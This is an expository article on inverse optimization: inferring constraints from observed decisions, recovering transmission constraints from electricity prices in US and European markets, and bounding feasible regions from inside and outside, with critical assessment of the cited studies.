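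Tan and colleagues compared this formula with two other ways of computing the gradient. One differentiates the optimality conditions, and the other works backwards through every step of the linear-programming solver. *Deep Inverse Optimization* (2018), by the same three researchers, used the second approach but did not require the observed decisions to be feasible. In the newer paper, they gave the gradients from each of the three methods to a standard solver that repeatedly replaces the outer problem with a quadratic approximation.

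### How often it worked

The main test used 100 artificial linear programs, each with 10 variables, 80 constraints and six unknown weights. Each had 20 observed decisions for learning and 20 for testing. A method succeeded if it reduced the cost-based loss on the 20 learning decisions to zero. The gradient methods succeeded in 60–75% of cases, compared with 25% for COBYLA, a solver that estimates slopes from points it has already tried. Random search failed, although it typically tried thousands of settings per case. The results were similar for five other problem sizes.

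The researchers also tried learning all 890 costs, coefficients and limits of a program directly. The gradient methods succeeded every time, but each case had only one observed decision and nothing to test the answer on. Chan and Kaw had shown that tilting a single face of the feasible region is enough to make one decision optimal. The result is therefore evidence that the search can handle many unknowns, but it doesn't show that the search found the true constraints.

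A more realistic test used traffic flows on a small road network. The cost of a road depended on its length, its toll and the time of day, and its capacity was a straight-line function of its length. The formulas had seven weights in total, two of them for the capacities. The gradient methods again had lower errors than COBYLA and random search, on both the learning data and the test data. But Tan and colleagues had given the model the correct formulas for costs and capacities, which an observer of real traffic would have to guess. They left the cases of wrong formulas and noisy data to future work.

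The predictions can be wrong even when the formula is right and the fit is perfect. In a small example from the paper, the constraints are known and only the two cost weights are unknown. Each of two activities can run at any level up to 1, and their total can't exceed the larger of 1 and u₁ + u₂. The benefits per unit are w₁u₁ and w₂u₂, and the true weights are both 1. The data consist of one decision at u = (1, 1/3), where the first activity is better, and one at u = (1/3, 1), where the second is better.

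Any ratio w₁/w₂ between 1/3 and 3 reproduces both decisions. The search started from a ratio of 4 and stopped at about 2.9, just inside that range. At u = (1/2, 5/6), the ratio must be below 5/3 to give the right decision. The learned model therefore set the wrong activity to full level and lost 22% of the achievable benefit, despite fitting its training data without error.

This happens because the solution of a linear program jumps from one corner to another as the conditions change, so many different weights can give the same decisions until the conditions cross a jump. Tan and colleagues suggest that observations just on either side of a jump are much more valuable than others. An observer who can't choose the conditions may have to wait a long time for such observations. Tan and colleagues also say it isn't clear what kind of penalty on the weights would reliably improve predictions.

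### More recent work

Ren and colleagues also learn constraints from many pairs of conditions and decisions, and allow for noise in the decisions. By contrast, *Uncertainty Quantification in Data-Driven Inverse Optimization via Bayesian Inference* (2026) lets the feasible region vary with the observed conditions but assumes the region is known.

In decision-focused learning, a related area of machine learning, the learner observes costs instead of decisions and trains a predictor to lead to good decisions (*Pooled Inverse Optimization*, 2026). Relatively few papers in that field have tried to predict constraints, according to *Feasibility-Aware Decision-Focused Learning for Predicting Parameters in the Constraints* (2025). Gradients are also less useful when decisions have to be whole numbers, because a small change in a coefficient usually leaves the decision the same, so its gradient is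 almost always zero. CombOptNet handles such problems by constructing a substitute gradient from the distance between a solution and the constraints.

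## Reading a power grid's constraints from electricity prices

Known shadow prices make coefficients easier to infer, and many electricity market operators publish prices that they calculate from shadow prices. An operator collects offers from generators and bids from buyers, then finds the cheapest way to meet demand with the available power stations and transmission lines. When some lines are full, the cheapest power can't reach everyone, so the price of electricity often depends on the place, as *LMPs for (Technically-Inclined) Dummies* (2019) explains. The *locational marginal price* at a place is the cost of supplying one more unit of power there.

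### Two towns and one line

Suppose generators in town A offer power at $20 per megawatt-hour and generators in town B offer it at $50, and both have plenty of capacity. Town B needs 100 megawatts (MW), town A needs none, and the line between them can carry 60 MW. If A generates x₁ and B generates x₂, the operator's problem is to

minimize 20x₁ + 50x₂

subject to x₁ + x₂ = 100, x₁ ≤ 60, x₁ ≥ 0, x₂ ≥ 0.

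The cheapest plan takes 60 MW from A and 40 MW from B. One more megawatt of demand in A would cost $20 an hour, because A's generators could supply it without using the line. In B it would cost $50, because the line is full. These costs are the prices in A and B. One more megawatt of line capacity would let $20 power from A replace $50 power from B, saving $30 an hour, which is the line's shadow price.

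An observer who sees only the two prices can tell that the line is full, because otherwise B would be buying more of A's cheaper power. But the prices don't depend on how much the line can carry, as long as it is full:

| Line capacity | Power on the line | Price in A | Price in B | Line's shadow price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10 MW | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| 60 MW | 60 MW | $20 | $50 | $30 |
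| 90 MW | 90 MW | $20 | $50 | $30 |
| 150 MW | 100 MW | $20 | $20 | $0 |

To find the line's capacity, the observer also needs to know how much power A generated and used. If A generated 60 MW and used none of it, and the observer can tell from the prices that the line was full, then the line's capacity is 60 MW.

In the last row, the line is below its limit, so A supplies all the power and the prices are equal. An observer can learn from the quantities only that the line can carry at least 100 MW, and can't tell from the prices alone that it has a limit.

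### Grids with loops

If only one line connects A and B, all the power sent from A to B flows through it, so its coefficient is 1. In a grid with loops, power spreads over every available path, and the coefficients describe how it divides.

*Locational Marginal Prices Obey DC Circuit Laws* (Baker and Gangammanavar, 2024) gives an example with three identical lines that form a triangle. The prices at the corners are $0, $20 and $40, and the line between the $0 and $40 corners is at capacity. That line's shadow price is $60, although the prices at its ends differ by only $40.

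This is because two-thirds of the power sent from the $0 corner to the $40 corner takes the direct line, and one-third goes through the $20 corner. One more megawatt of capacity on the direct line therefore lets 1.5 MW more reach the $40 corner, which saves 1.5 × 40 = $60. The full line also affects the price at the $20 corner, even though it doesn't connect there, because it carries one-third of the power sent from that corner to the $40 corner. The price difference between those two corners is therefore 60 × 1/3 = $20.

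The same relationship holds in larger grids. Choose one place r as the reference, and let aₖᵢ be the share of the power sent from place i to r that flows through line k. If pᵢ is the price at i and yₖ is the shadow price of line k's limit, then, ignoring losses,

pᵣ − pᵢ = y₁a₁ᵢ + … + yₘaₘᵢ.

Lines with spare capacity drop out of the equation because their shadow prices are zero. An observer who sees only the electricity prices knows the left side of the equation but can't separate the shadow prices from the coefficients. A price difference of $40 could come from a shadow price of $60 and a coefficient of 2/3, or from a shadow price of $80 and a coefficient of 1/2.

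Baker and Gangammanavar point out that congestion can cause negative prices even if no generator makes a negative offer. For example, if the generators at the second and third corners of the triangle charged $20 and $50, and the same line was full, the price at the first corner would be −$10. Using one more megawatt there would relieve the full line. The $20 generator could then produce 2 MW more and the $50 generator 1 MW less, which would lower the total cost by $10.

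### The Midcontinent market

Birge and colleagues used these relationships to infer the constraints that the Midcontinent ISO did not reveal. A later article, *Network Structure and its Impact on Commodity Markets* (Birge, 2021), attributes the secrecy to the US Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002.

The operator released nearly everything else, including the offers and bids, the power generated and consumed at each place, the locational prices, and the shadow price of each active transmission constraint. The researchers therefore had the solutions to both the forward problem and its dual. They also knew the costs, because the offers were public. *Data-Driven Inverse Optimization for Marginal Offer Price Recovery in Electricity Markets* (2023) covers the opposite case, in which the observer knows the network and infers the offers.

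If the shadow prices are known, the equation above is linear in the coefficients. Suppose a grid has two constraints. In one five-minute interval their shadow prices are 60 and 0, and the price at some place is $40 below the reference price. The first coefficient for that place must be 40/60, or 2/3. In another interval the shadow prices are 30 and 40, and the difference is $30. The first constraint accounts for 30 × 2/3 = $20 of this, which leaves $10, so the second coefficient is 10/40, or 1/4. The second interval alone would not determine the coefficients, because many pairs satisfy 30a₁ + 40a₂ = 30.

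Birge and his coauthors proved a general condition under which this works. Real grids lose some power in transmission, so each place also has an unknown loss factor. With K constraints and L places, there are (K + 1)L unknowns, and the data identify all of them if they provide (K + 1)L independent equations. The limits can then be calculated, because whenever a constraint is active, its limit equals the flow implied by the coefficients and the recorded quantities.

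This condition fails for any constraint that is never active during the period, since its shadow price is always zero. It also fails if two constraints are only active together, with shadow prices in a fixed ratio, because the observer can't tell their effects apart. The grid also has to stay the same throughout, so an observer who waits for more varied data risks the operator reconfiguring it.

The method assumes that the data contain no noise. As Chan and colleagues describe it, the estimated constraints must make every observed outcome feasible and satisfy complementary slackness exactly. According to an earlier summary by Hortacsu, the method also requires that the market allocate power optimally and that its prices be shadow prices. This second assumption is more plausible here than in most applications of inverse optimization, because the decision maker is a computer program that solves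 a known kind of problem.

To test the recovered constraints, the researchers put them back into the market-clearing problem and calculated prices. Across a range of cases from 2010 and 2011, the calculated prices had a 92% correlation with the actual ones. This is good evidence that the constraints capture much of what drives prices, but weaker evidence that any single coefficient is accurate. Correlation is unaffected by errors of scale, and prices in different places tend to rise and fall together with fuel costs and demand, whatever the constraints are.

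Birge and colleagues also used the constraints to study market power. A generator's *residual demand* at a given price is the demand left after its competitors have sold what they offer at that price. If residual demand barely falls when the generator raises its price, the generator has market power. Full transmission lines can create market power by keeping competitors' power out. In a case study, the rate at which residual demand changed with price correlated with the coefficients of certain transmission constraints. A regulator without access to the grid model could use such results to decide which generators to watch.

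The approach is less precise where nobody publishes shadow prices. Birge describes a study of gasoline in the southeastern United States, where fuel moves by pipeline, ship, truck and rail and no operator clears the market. If the market is competitive and no route is full, prices in two cities can't differ by more than the cost of transport between them. A larger difference suggests that a route has filled up, but doesn't show how much the route can carry. The researchers had to assume how often routes filled up, and then looked for the periods that fit best. After the Colonial Pipeline disruption in 2016, they found large and lasting surcharges in Nashville and Atlanta but little effect in northern North Carolina and Virginia, possibly because they had other sources of supply.

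### Using only the prices

Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick (2013), in *Grid Topology Identification using Electricity Prices*, tried to recover a grid from locational prices without using the offers, the quantities or the shadow prices. Their method relies on a matrix called the *grid Laplacian*, which records which places have a line between them and how easily power flows along it. Each row belongs to one place. For the triangle of identical lines, the Laplacian is

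| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Third | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix by the prices 0, 20 and 40 gives −60, 0 and 60. The result is zero except at the two ends of the full line, where it is minus the shadow price at one end and plus the shadow price at the other. In a large grid with only a few full lines, nearly all the entries of the result would be zero.

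If the prices for many intervals form the columns of a matrix Π, then, apart from losses,

Π = B⁻¹S,

where B is the Laplacian without the row and column of a reference place (which makes it invertible) and S is a matrix of mostly zeros. The researchers know neither B nor S. They look for a pair that fits the prices and has few nonzero entries, because most places in a grid have lines to only a few others and few lines are full at once. Counting nonzero entries makes the problem NP-hard, so they penalize the sum of the entries' absolute values instead, which gives a convex problem. Another term stops the method from setting everything to zero.

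But different grids can produce the same prices. Suppose the triangle had no line between its first and third corners, leaving a chain in which power had to pass through the second. If both remaining lines were full, each with a shadow price of $20, the prices would again be 0, 20 and 40. Published shadow prices would distinguish the two grids, since the triangle has one active constraint at $60 and the chain has two at $20. Without them, the observer needs prices from other intervals. When only the line between the first and third corners is full, the triangle's second price is always halfway between the other two, whereas in the chain it could be anywhere between them.

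Prices also can't determine the overall scale of B. Doubling both B and S leaves Π unchanged, so *Online Energy Price Matrix Factorization for Power Grid Topology Tracking* (Kekatos, Giannakis and Baldick, 2014) sets the largest diagonal entry to 1. The scale isn't needed to predict how power divides among the lines, because that depends only on how the lines compare with each other.

The 2013 test used a standard model grid with 14 places and 20 lines. The researchers simulated one day of prices in 288 five-minute intervals, and at least one line was full in 168 of them. They chose the strength of the penalties by repeatedly hiding 10% of the prices and checking how well the method filled them in. The calculation took less than a minute on an ordinary computer. The researchers compared pictures of the true and recovered matrices and called the results encouraging, but they gave no error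 rate for the lines.

The later paper again used simulated prices, this time on a grid with 30 places and 41 lines, with real demand data from 20 sites scaled to fit the grid. After the researchers removed intervals with no congestion or no feasible solution, 240 intervals from one day remained, and only three lines were ever full. Every column of prices was therefore a combination of three patterns, which is too few to determine most of the 29-by-29 matrix B, so much of the recovered grid depends on the assumption that the grid has few lines. The researchers also chose the penalties so that the average number of lines per place matched the true value, which an outsider would need to know or guess.

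They then tested whether the method could follow changes in the grid, using a version that updates its estimate each time new prices arrive instead of starting again. They simulated prices for January 2008 and moved two lines on the 15th. The method quickly detected one move. For the other, it had wrongly shown the new line as present before the change, and it corrected its estimate afterwards.

Both tests favoured the method because the researchers generated the prices with the linear model it assumes. Real grids carry alternating current, whose equations are nonlinear. This may matter less for prices, since many operators also use the linear approximation to clear their markets and then add a correction for losses. *Inverse Optimal Power Flow* formulates the inverse problem with the full alternating-current equations, which include voltages and no longer form a linear program. Kekatos and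 his coauthors left open when prices identify the grid and how well the method works on real market data.

### Tomorrow's constraints in Europe

European markets have a different problem. They set one price for a whole zone, which is often a country, and limit trade between zones with constraints of the form

a₁n₁ + … + a_z n_z ≤ b,

where each n is a zone's exports minus its imports, each a is the effect of those exports on a particular line, and b is the capacity left for trade. This system, *flow-based market coupling*, has covered 12 zones from France to Romania since the summer of 2022. The grid operators publish the coefficients and limits, but only after the market has cleared. A trader can therefore look up yesterday's constraints but has to predict tomorrow's.

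The coefficients change because they depend on which power stations produce a zone's extra exports. Each grid operator makes its own assumption about this, and many don't publish theirs. Operators also check that the grid could withstand the failure of a line, so a constraint may limit the flow on one line after a different line fails.

In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Modelling Flow-based Market Coupling in the CORE region*, Riskutia (2023) tried to reconstruct these assumptions. For each zone, Riskutia took five possible rules for sharing out the extra production and found the mixture that best matched the published coefficients. In most zones the best match was a rule that counts only flexible units, such as gas and pumped-storage plants. The calculated coefficients still differed from the published ones by about 30% on average and did not reproduce many of their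 sudden changes. Riskutia used inverse optimization only for the generators' costs.

The forecasts for February 2023 compared several versions of the constraints. One version included only lines on which trade between zones had an effect of at least 10%. Another lowered the threshold to 5%, which added constraints and made the feasible region smaller. A third reused the constraints the operators had published the day before.

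The choice had little effect on the average error of the price forecasts. The forecasts with the 10% threshold were about as accurate as those with the previous day's constraints, and on average slightly more accurate than those of a commercial machine-learning model. The choice had a large effect on the forecasts of flows between countries, for which the previous day's constraints were better on average than either reconstruction. With the 5% threshold, the region excluded 82% of the observed flows between Germany and Austria. With the 10% threshold, the region between Croatia and Hungary contained 99% of the observed flows, but it was so large that the model predicted far too much power flowing to Croatia.

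In the two-town example, a 10 MW line and a 90 MW line give the same prices, although the larger line carries nine times as much power. Prices depend mainly on which generators would supply the next unit in each place, and these can be the same under quite different constraints. So accurate price forecasts, including the 92% correlation in the Midcontinent study, are weak evidence that a model has the right constraints, and checking its predicted flows is a better test.

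Riskutia suggests inferring the feasible region directly with methods such as those of Chan and Kaw or Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh. This would avoid guessing the operators' rules, but the inferred constraints would no longer correspond to particular lines, so a trader couldn't use them to predict what happens when a line is out of service.

### Should operators publish less?

Operators publish market data so that buyers and sellers can compete on equal terms and outsiders can check the prices. But Kekatos and colleagues warn that the same data can reveal sensitive information about the grid. Someone who wants to feed an operator false measurements undetected needs precise information about the network. A trader who knows which lines are likely to reach capacity can bid more cleverly or manipulate the market.

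An attacker needs an accurate model of the grid to sabotage it, and price data alone give a rough one that depends on assumptions wherever lines are rarely full. A trader trying to manipulate the market needs to know only the constraints that affect prices, which Birge and colleagues could recover. Keeping the grid model secret while publishing the shadow prices therefore offers some protection against sabotage but much less against manipulation. The secrecy may even help the most sophisticated traders, who can work out the constraints when their smaller competitors can't.

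An operator could stop publishing the shadow prices of individual constraints. Observers would then have to use methods based only on locational prices, which leave ambiguities. But honest participants would also find it harder to understand why prices differ, and outside regulators and researchers would lose a way of studying market power. The operator could hardly hide the locational prices themselves, because people trade at them.

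Publishing the data later, as in Europe, makes the next day's market harder to predict but does little to hide the physical grid. The grid changes slowly, so last month's data are nearly as useful to an attacker as today's. Kekatos and colleagues expect that more frequent prices and faster-changing offers would reveal more of the network. Start-ups already provide price, generation and emissions data in real time, according to lecture slides from the University of Michigan.

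## Bounding the feasible region from inside and outside

An observer often needs to know only whether a decision is possible, not which resource or power line causes a limit. A customer who wants two tables and a chair tomorrow cares much more about whether the workshop can make them than about whether labour or table tops would run out first. In such cases the observer can skip the individual constraints and sort decisions into those that are certainly possible, those that are certainly impossible, and those that could be either, which also avoids having to guess how many constraints there are.

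### Two bounds for the workshop

Suppose the observer knows the cost vector behind each observed decision and assumes that the workshop always chose the best plan from the same convex region.

An *inner bound* is a set certain to lie inside the feasible region. Every observed decision was feasible, and in a convex region every weighted average of feasible decisions is feasible too. From n observed decisions, the observer gets the inner bound

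λ₁x̂₁ + … + λₙx̂ₙ, for all weights λₖ ≥ 0 that add up to 1.

An *outer bound* is a set certain to contain the feasible region. If a decision would have been cheaper than the one the workshop chose at the same costs, it can't have been feasible. The outer bound is everything that survives this test:

cₖ·x ≥ cₖ·x̂ₖ for k = 1, …, n.

The observer has seen the workshop make (3,1) at profits (3,2) and (1,3) at profits (2,3), and also knows that making nothing is feasible. The inner bound is the triangle with corners (0,0), (3,1) and (1,3), with area 4. The outer bound is the set of nonnegative plans with 3x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 11 and 2x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 11. Its corners are (0,0), (3⅔,0), (2.2,2.2) and (0,3⅔), and its area is about 8.07. The true feasible region, a pentagon with area 7, lies between them.

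| Plan | Profit on the two days | What the observer can conclude | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tables, 1 chair | 8 and 7 | Feasible | Feasible |
| 3 tables | 9 and 6 | Undecided | Feasible |
| 3½ tables | 10.5 and 7 | Undecided | Infeasible |
| 4 tables | 12 and 8 | Infeasible | Infeasible |

The observer can check a plan against the outer bound just by computing its profit at each day's prices. Checking it against the inner bound requires solving a small linear program to find suitable weights. For two tables and a chair, the weights are 5/8 on (3,1), 1/8 on (1,3) and 1/4 on making nothing.

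Economists often add an assumption called *free disposal*, which here means that the workshop can always make less. If it can make (3,1), it can also make (3,0), and if it can make (1,3), it can also make (0,3). The inner bound now has all five corners of the true region, and its area rises from 4 to 7. The observer still can't tell that this is the whole region, because the outer bound hasn't moved and making 3½ tables might be feasible. Free disposal can't shrink the outer bound, since making less never earns more when every product is profitable. The assumption can be false, for example when a contract requires the workshop to deliver a chair every day and so prevents it from making only tables.

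### Gaps that no prices reveal

The inner bound can be wrong if the region isn't convex. Suppose workers lose time changing tools when they split the day evenly, so the workshop can make (3,1) or (1,3) but not (2,2). The inner bound includes (2,2) because that point is halfway between the other two.

More data wouldn't correct this, because (2,2) earns the average of what (3,1) and (1,3) earn, so one of those is at least as good whatever the profits are. The University of Wisconsin lecture notes *Lecture 2* state more generally that the missing part of a nonconvex region never contains a plan that beats all the others. An observer who saw every tied choice at every price could learn that the region has a gap, but not exactly which plans in the gap are missing.

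Without convexity, the observer can keep only the observed decisions and whatever free disposal adds to them. For the workshop, that leaves two overlapping rectangles that together cover an area of 5 instead of 7. The outer bound is still valid because it requires only that the workshop chose well.

Whether convexity is a reasonable assumption may depend on the length of the period. A workshop that makes (3,1) on Monday and (1,3) on Tuesday has averaged (2,2) over the two days, even if it could never make (2,2) in a single day.

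### Testing whether any region fits

These bounds come from the economics of production, where the feasible region is the set of inputs and outputs that a firm's technology allows. Economists had usually chosen a formula for the technology and fitted it to data. If the fit was poor, they couldn't tell whether the formula was wrong or the firm wasn't maximizing profit. Hanoch and Rothschild (1972), in *Testing the assumptions of production theory*, proposed checking the data against the theory's assumptions without choosing a formula. Varian (1984), in *The Nonparametric Approach to Production Analysis*, showed how to run such tests, estimate the technology and forecast what a firm would do in new situations.

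If p is the vector of profits per unit, the test is

pₖ·x̂ₖ ≥ pₖ·x̂ⱼ for every pair of days k and j.

The *weak axiom of profit maximization* says that no plan from another day would have earned more at today's prices. It holds exactly when the inner bound lies inside the outer bound. *Lecture 2* proves that if the data satisfy the axiom, a region fits them if and only if it contains every observed decision and stays within the outer bound. The observer therefore can't narrow the range of possible regions further without more data or another assumption, such as convexity.

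The workshop passes because each plan earned 11 on its own day and would have earned 9 on the other. If the workshop had swapped the plans, it would have earned 9 each day when it could have earned 11, and no fixed region would make both choices optimal.

Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit in Optimizing Models*, argued that exact optimization is not a very plausible hypothesis, and that economists should measure how much profit a firm gave up. In the failed example, this is 11/9 − 1, or about 22%. Varian suggested 5% as a reasonable threshold for calling a violation small. For data that fail the test, Maindiratta and Banker (1988), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Technical and Allocative Efficiencies in Production*, instead identified which firms could still have been maximizing profit, given that every observed plan was possible.

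A failed test can also mean that the feasible region changed. *A Programming Approach to Estimate Production Functions* (Lambert, 1997) applied the test to US agriculture from 1948 to 1983. At a given year's prices, an earlier year's plan would have been more profitable than that year's own plan in 3.5% of comparisons, and a later year's plan in 90.8%. Lambert attributed this mostly to better technology, since farmers in 1950 couldn't have used the methods of 1980. Data errors were a less likely explanation, because they would have to be about ten times as large to account for the later-year violations as for the earlier-year ones.

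If the region only grows, the observer can still bound it in a given year. The inner bound can use that year's decisions and all earlier ones. The outer bound can use that year's decisions and all later ones, because anything feasible in 1950 was still feasible in 1980 and was no better than what farmers chose in 1980.

### How quickly the gap closes

Given the prices, the outer bound depends only on how much the workshop earned, so knowing that it earned 11 on both days is enough to draw the bound, whatever it made. The best achievable profit, as a function of the prices, is the region's *support function*, which measures how far the region extends in each direction. A closed, bounded, convex region is fully determined by its support function.

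Three more days, with profits of (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1), would be enough to shrink the workshop's outer bound to the true pentagon. The workshop would earn 3, 3 and 4 on those days, which are the original limits on tables, chairs and labour. But an observer who can't choose the prices might wait a long time for a day like the first, when chairs earn exactly nothing.

Someone who can choose the prices can check the faces of the inner bound one at a time. For each face, they set prices perpendicular to it and see whether the workshop can go beyond it. In the triangle, the face between (3,1) and (1,3) is tested with profits of (1,1). The workshop earns 4, the same as at either corner, which confirms the face. The face between (0,0) and (3,1) is tested with profits of (1,−3), so each chair loses 3. The workshop makes (3,0), which is a new corner, and the inner bound grows. The opposite face gives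 (0,3) in the same way. Checking the four new faces confirms them all, so seven questions recover the pentagon exactly.

Csirmaz (2018), in *Inner approximation algorithm for solving linear multiobjective optimization problems*, analysed methods of this kind. Each question either confirms a face or finds a new corner, so the number of questions is at most the total number of faces and corners of the true region. This bound holds only if every answer is a corner. If the workshop could answer with any of several tied plans, the bound would be exponentially worse. The calculation between questions can also become slow in six or more dimensions, because the intermediate shapes can have far more faces or corners than the final one.

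*ORACLE* (2025) uses both bounds to plan energy systems, where a planner may want to see every design that costs close to the minimum. The method takes a point in the outer bound and computes the nearest feasible design, which enlarges the inner bound and, where possible, cuts the outer one. It stops when the distance between the bounds is below a chosen tolerance. The planner can do this because they can solve the forward problem as often as they like, whereas an observer of someone else's decisions is limited to the prices that occur.

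Guntuboyina (2012), in *Optimal rates of convergence for convex set estimation from support functions*, studied an observer who measures a convex region's support function in n directions, with random error each time. For the hardest regions, even the best method's average squared error shrinks only in proportion to n^(−4/(d+3)), where d is the number of dimensions. Halving the error takes about 2.4 times as many measurements in two dimensions, about 9.5 times as many in ten, and about 150 times as many in 26, the number of foods in the diet study by Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh. A region with only a few flat faces may be easier to learn, but without that assumption, the gap between the bounds will usually stay wide when there are many variables.

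### Choosing one region between the bounds

Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh use only one cost vector, so their outer bound consists of any constraints the observer already knows and one inequality, c·x ≥ c·x̂₀, where x̂₀ is the best observed decision. If the observer had seen only the workshop's first day, the outer bound would have an area of about 10.1.

They prove that every region that fits contains all weighted averages of the observations and lies inside this half-space. The largest such region is the part of the half-space that satisfies the known constraints. They also show that any set of linear constraints that all the observations satisfy will fit once the observer adds the half-space and the known constraints.

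This is how they avoid multiplying unknowns. The half-space has the cost vector as its coefficients, so a shadow price of 1 on the half-space and 0 on everything else always satisfies the optimality conditions. The observer can then drop those conditions, and what remains is

aᵢ·x̂ₖ ≤ bᵢ for every constraint i and observation k,

which is linear in the unknowns aᵢ and bᵢ.

The observer still has to exclude all-zero coefficients. In their experiments, Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh required the coefficients of each constraint to add up to 1 or −1, which needs only a few yes-or-no variables. However, this also excludes constraints whose coefficients add up to zero, such as x₁ ≤ x₂. For example, this version can't exactly represent the constraint that a person never eats more servings of sausage than of bread.

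Many regions satisfy the remaining conditions, so the observer needs a *loss function* to choose between them. In one example, the observations are (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1.5,1.5) and (2,2), and (2,2) is the best. The known constraints are x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and the half-space x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4, and the observer looks for four more. The results were very different:

| Loss function | What it minimizes | Resulting region |
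|---|---|---|
| Indifference | Nothing | The whole infinite strip between the known constraints |
| Adjacency | Total distance from the observations to the constraints | The part of the strip with x₂ ≥ 1, which is still infinite |
| Fairness | Differences between the observations in their total distance from the constraints | A confined region around the observations |
| Compactness | Each observation's distance from its nearest constraint | A region whose new constraints each pass through two observations |
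| Fairness, then adjacency | Total distance, among the fairest solutions | The square with corners at four of the observations |

The indifference loss happened to return the largest region that fits, although infinitely many others were just as good. The combined loss returned the smallest. All five regions contain the observations and make (2,2) optimal, so the choice among them came from the loss function rather than the data.

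The same is true when the observer starts from a guess and looks for the closest region that fits. If the guess already contains all the observations, the method only adds the half-space and the known constraints, so a guess that is far too large stays far too large. Ghobadi and Mahmoudzadeh acknowledge that the results may be unreliable without a good guess, and offer the other loss functions as alternatives.

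A loss function can still be a sensible choice if the observer knows what the region is for. In the diet study, the goal was to recommend meals that a person might eat, and keeping the region close to past meals is a cautious way to do that. But the 30 inferred constraints then partly reflect how the recommendation system was designed, not only the person's tastes.

The researchers chose those constraints using the fairness loss and then the compactness loss. Besides the high-protein diet, they looked for the diet with the least sodium. Without the inferred constraints, this diet had only three foods and a lot of fruit. With them, it had six foods in moderate amounts. Its average distance from the recorded days fell from 19.0 to 14.5 servings, a smaller improvement than for the high-protein diet.

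Some improvement was almost inevitable, because the method draws constraints around the recorded meals and the researchers then measured the distance to those same meals. A better test would use meals the method hadn't seen. The half-space also means that the new diet can have a different mix of foods, but it can't have more protein than the highest-protein recorded day or less sodium than the lowest-sodium day.

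### Learning from rejected plans

Mahmoudzadeh and Ghobadi extended the method to curved objectives and constraints, and added decisions that an expert had rejected. With a curved objective, the decisions that are no better than x̂₀ don't form a half-space. The researchers use the half-space that touches this set at x̂₀:

∇f(x̂₀)·x ≥ ∇f(x̂₀)·x̂₀,

where f is the cost and ∇f is its gradient.

The half-space rules out some decisions that are worse than x̂₀. Suppose the decision maker minimizes x₁² + x₂² and the best accepted decision, x̂₀, is (1,1), with a cost of 2. The half-space is then x₁ + x₂ ≥ 2, which excludes (2,−0.5) even though that decision costs 4.25. If (2,−0.5) were feasible, every point between it and (1,1) would be feasible too. One of those points is (1.1,0.85), which costs about 1.93, so (1,1) wouldn't have been the best.

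Each rejected decision must break at least one constraint, and the method uses binary variables to choose which. In the worst case, it needs one constraint per rejected decision and one more to make x̂₀ optimal. The method assumes that no rejected decision lies inside the inner bound, because otherwise no convex region would fit the data.

Rejecting one decision can rule out others too. If an expert says that the workshop can't make 3.3 tables, then it can't make 3.5 either. Making no tables is feasible, so if 3.5 tables were feasible, convexity would make 3.3 feasible as well. Both plans are inside the outer bound from the two observed days, so the observer couldn't have excluded either from those choices alone.

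The researchers tested this on the radiotherapy plans, describing each plan by 14 measures, mostly radiation doses. They inferred ten linear constraints from a random 60% of the plans. Their loss function placed the constraints as far as possible from the rejected plans, which pushed the constraints towards the accepted plans. Among the remaining plans, on average, 98.4% of those inside the inferred region had been accepted, and 94.2% of the accepted plans were inside it.

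These figures are less impressive than they look. Most of the plans were altered copies of five real ones, four of which oncologists had accepted, so a rule that accepted everything would have been right about 80% of the time. All the rejected plans were versions of a single patient's plan, and random splitting put copies of the same plan in both the training and test sets, so the method may mostly have learned to recognize that patient. This would also explain why it still worked well when trained on only 20% of the plans. A fairer test would hold out every copy of a patient's plan and would need many more patients.

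### Which bound to use

An observer who will act on the answer should use the inner bound. The workshop can carry out any plan inside it, as long as the region is convex and hasn't shrunk, though a customer who keeps to these plans may turn down others that were possible. The outer bound is the cautious choice for showing that a plan was impossible. It supports the workshop's claim that it can't make four tables, but not the same claim about 3½ tables. Researchers in robotics make a similar distinction between states guaranteed to be safe and states guaranteed to be unsafe.

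A single region fitted between the bounds may include infeasible decisions and exclude feasible ones, and the loss function determines which mistake is more likely.

The two bounds together also give a range for forecasts, because at new profits the workshop must earn at least as much as the best plan in the inner bound and at most as much as the best plan in the outer bound. At profits of (1,1), which lie between the two observed pairs, the range is 4 to 4.4. At (1,0), which is further from anything observed, it is 3 to about 3.67. The workshop's actual earnings are at the lower end in both cases, but the observer cannot know this.

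The two bounds are also vulnerable to different mistakes. As Lambert points out, the inner bound doesn't depend on any assumption about behaviour, so it holds even when a decision is careless. If the workshop had made two tables and one chair at profits (3,2), earning only 8, that plan would still have been feasible. But the outer bound would have ruled out every plan that earns more than 8, including the three tables and one chair that the workshop could have made.

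## Decisions that fall inside or outside the fitted region

Real records contain careless decisions and measurement errors, so an observer has to fit a region that some decisions won't match, and then work out what the mismatches mean.

Suppose the rival has inferred the workshop's three limits, and the profits are again 3 per table and 2 per chair. Using the fitted region, the rival predicts that the workshop will make three tables and one chair, which earns 11 and uses all four units of labour.

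If the record shows (3,1.5) instead, the decision is outside the region, because it needs 4.5 units of labour. The record may be wrong, for example because a clerk included half a chair from the day before. Or the workshop may have 4.5 units of labour, in which case the rival drew the region too small.

If the record shows (3,0.5), the decision is within the region but earns only 10. The workshop may have made a mistake, or it may have only 3.5 units of labour, in which case the rival drew the region too large. It may also have four units and keep half a unit in reserve in case the work takes longer than usual.

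### Measuring the mismatch

Ren and colleagues fit a region by minimizing the average mismatch over all the recorded decisions, and they use two measures of mismatch. The *predictability loss* is the shortest distance that a decision would have to move to become optimal in the fitted problem:

minimize ‖γ‖

subject to x̂ + γ being in the fitted region,

c·(x̂ + γ) ≤ the lowest cost in the fitted region.

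The *suboptimality loss* leaves the decision where it is and makes separate allowances for infeasibility (γ_f) and excess cost (γ_o):

minimize ‖(γ_f, γ_o)‖

subject to the distance from x̂ to the fitted region ≤ γ_f,

c·x̂ − the lowest cost in the fitted region ≤ γ_o,

γ_f ≥ 0, γ_o ≥ 0.

For the workshop, the excess cost is the profit it gave up:

| Recorded plan | Distance to the best plan | Distance outside the region | Profit given up |
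|---|---|---|---|
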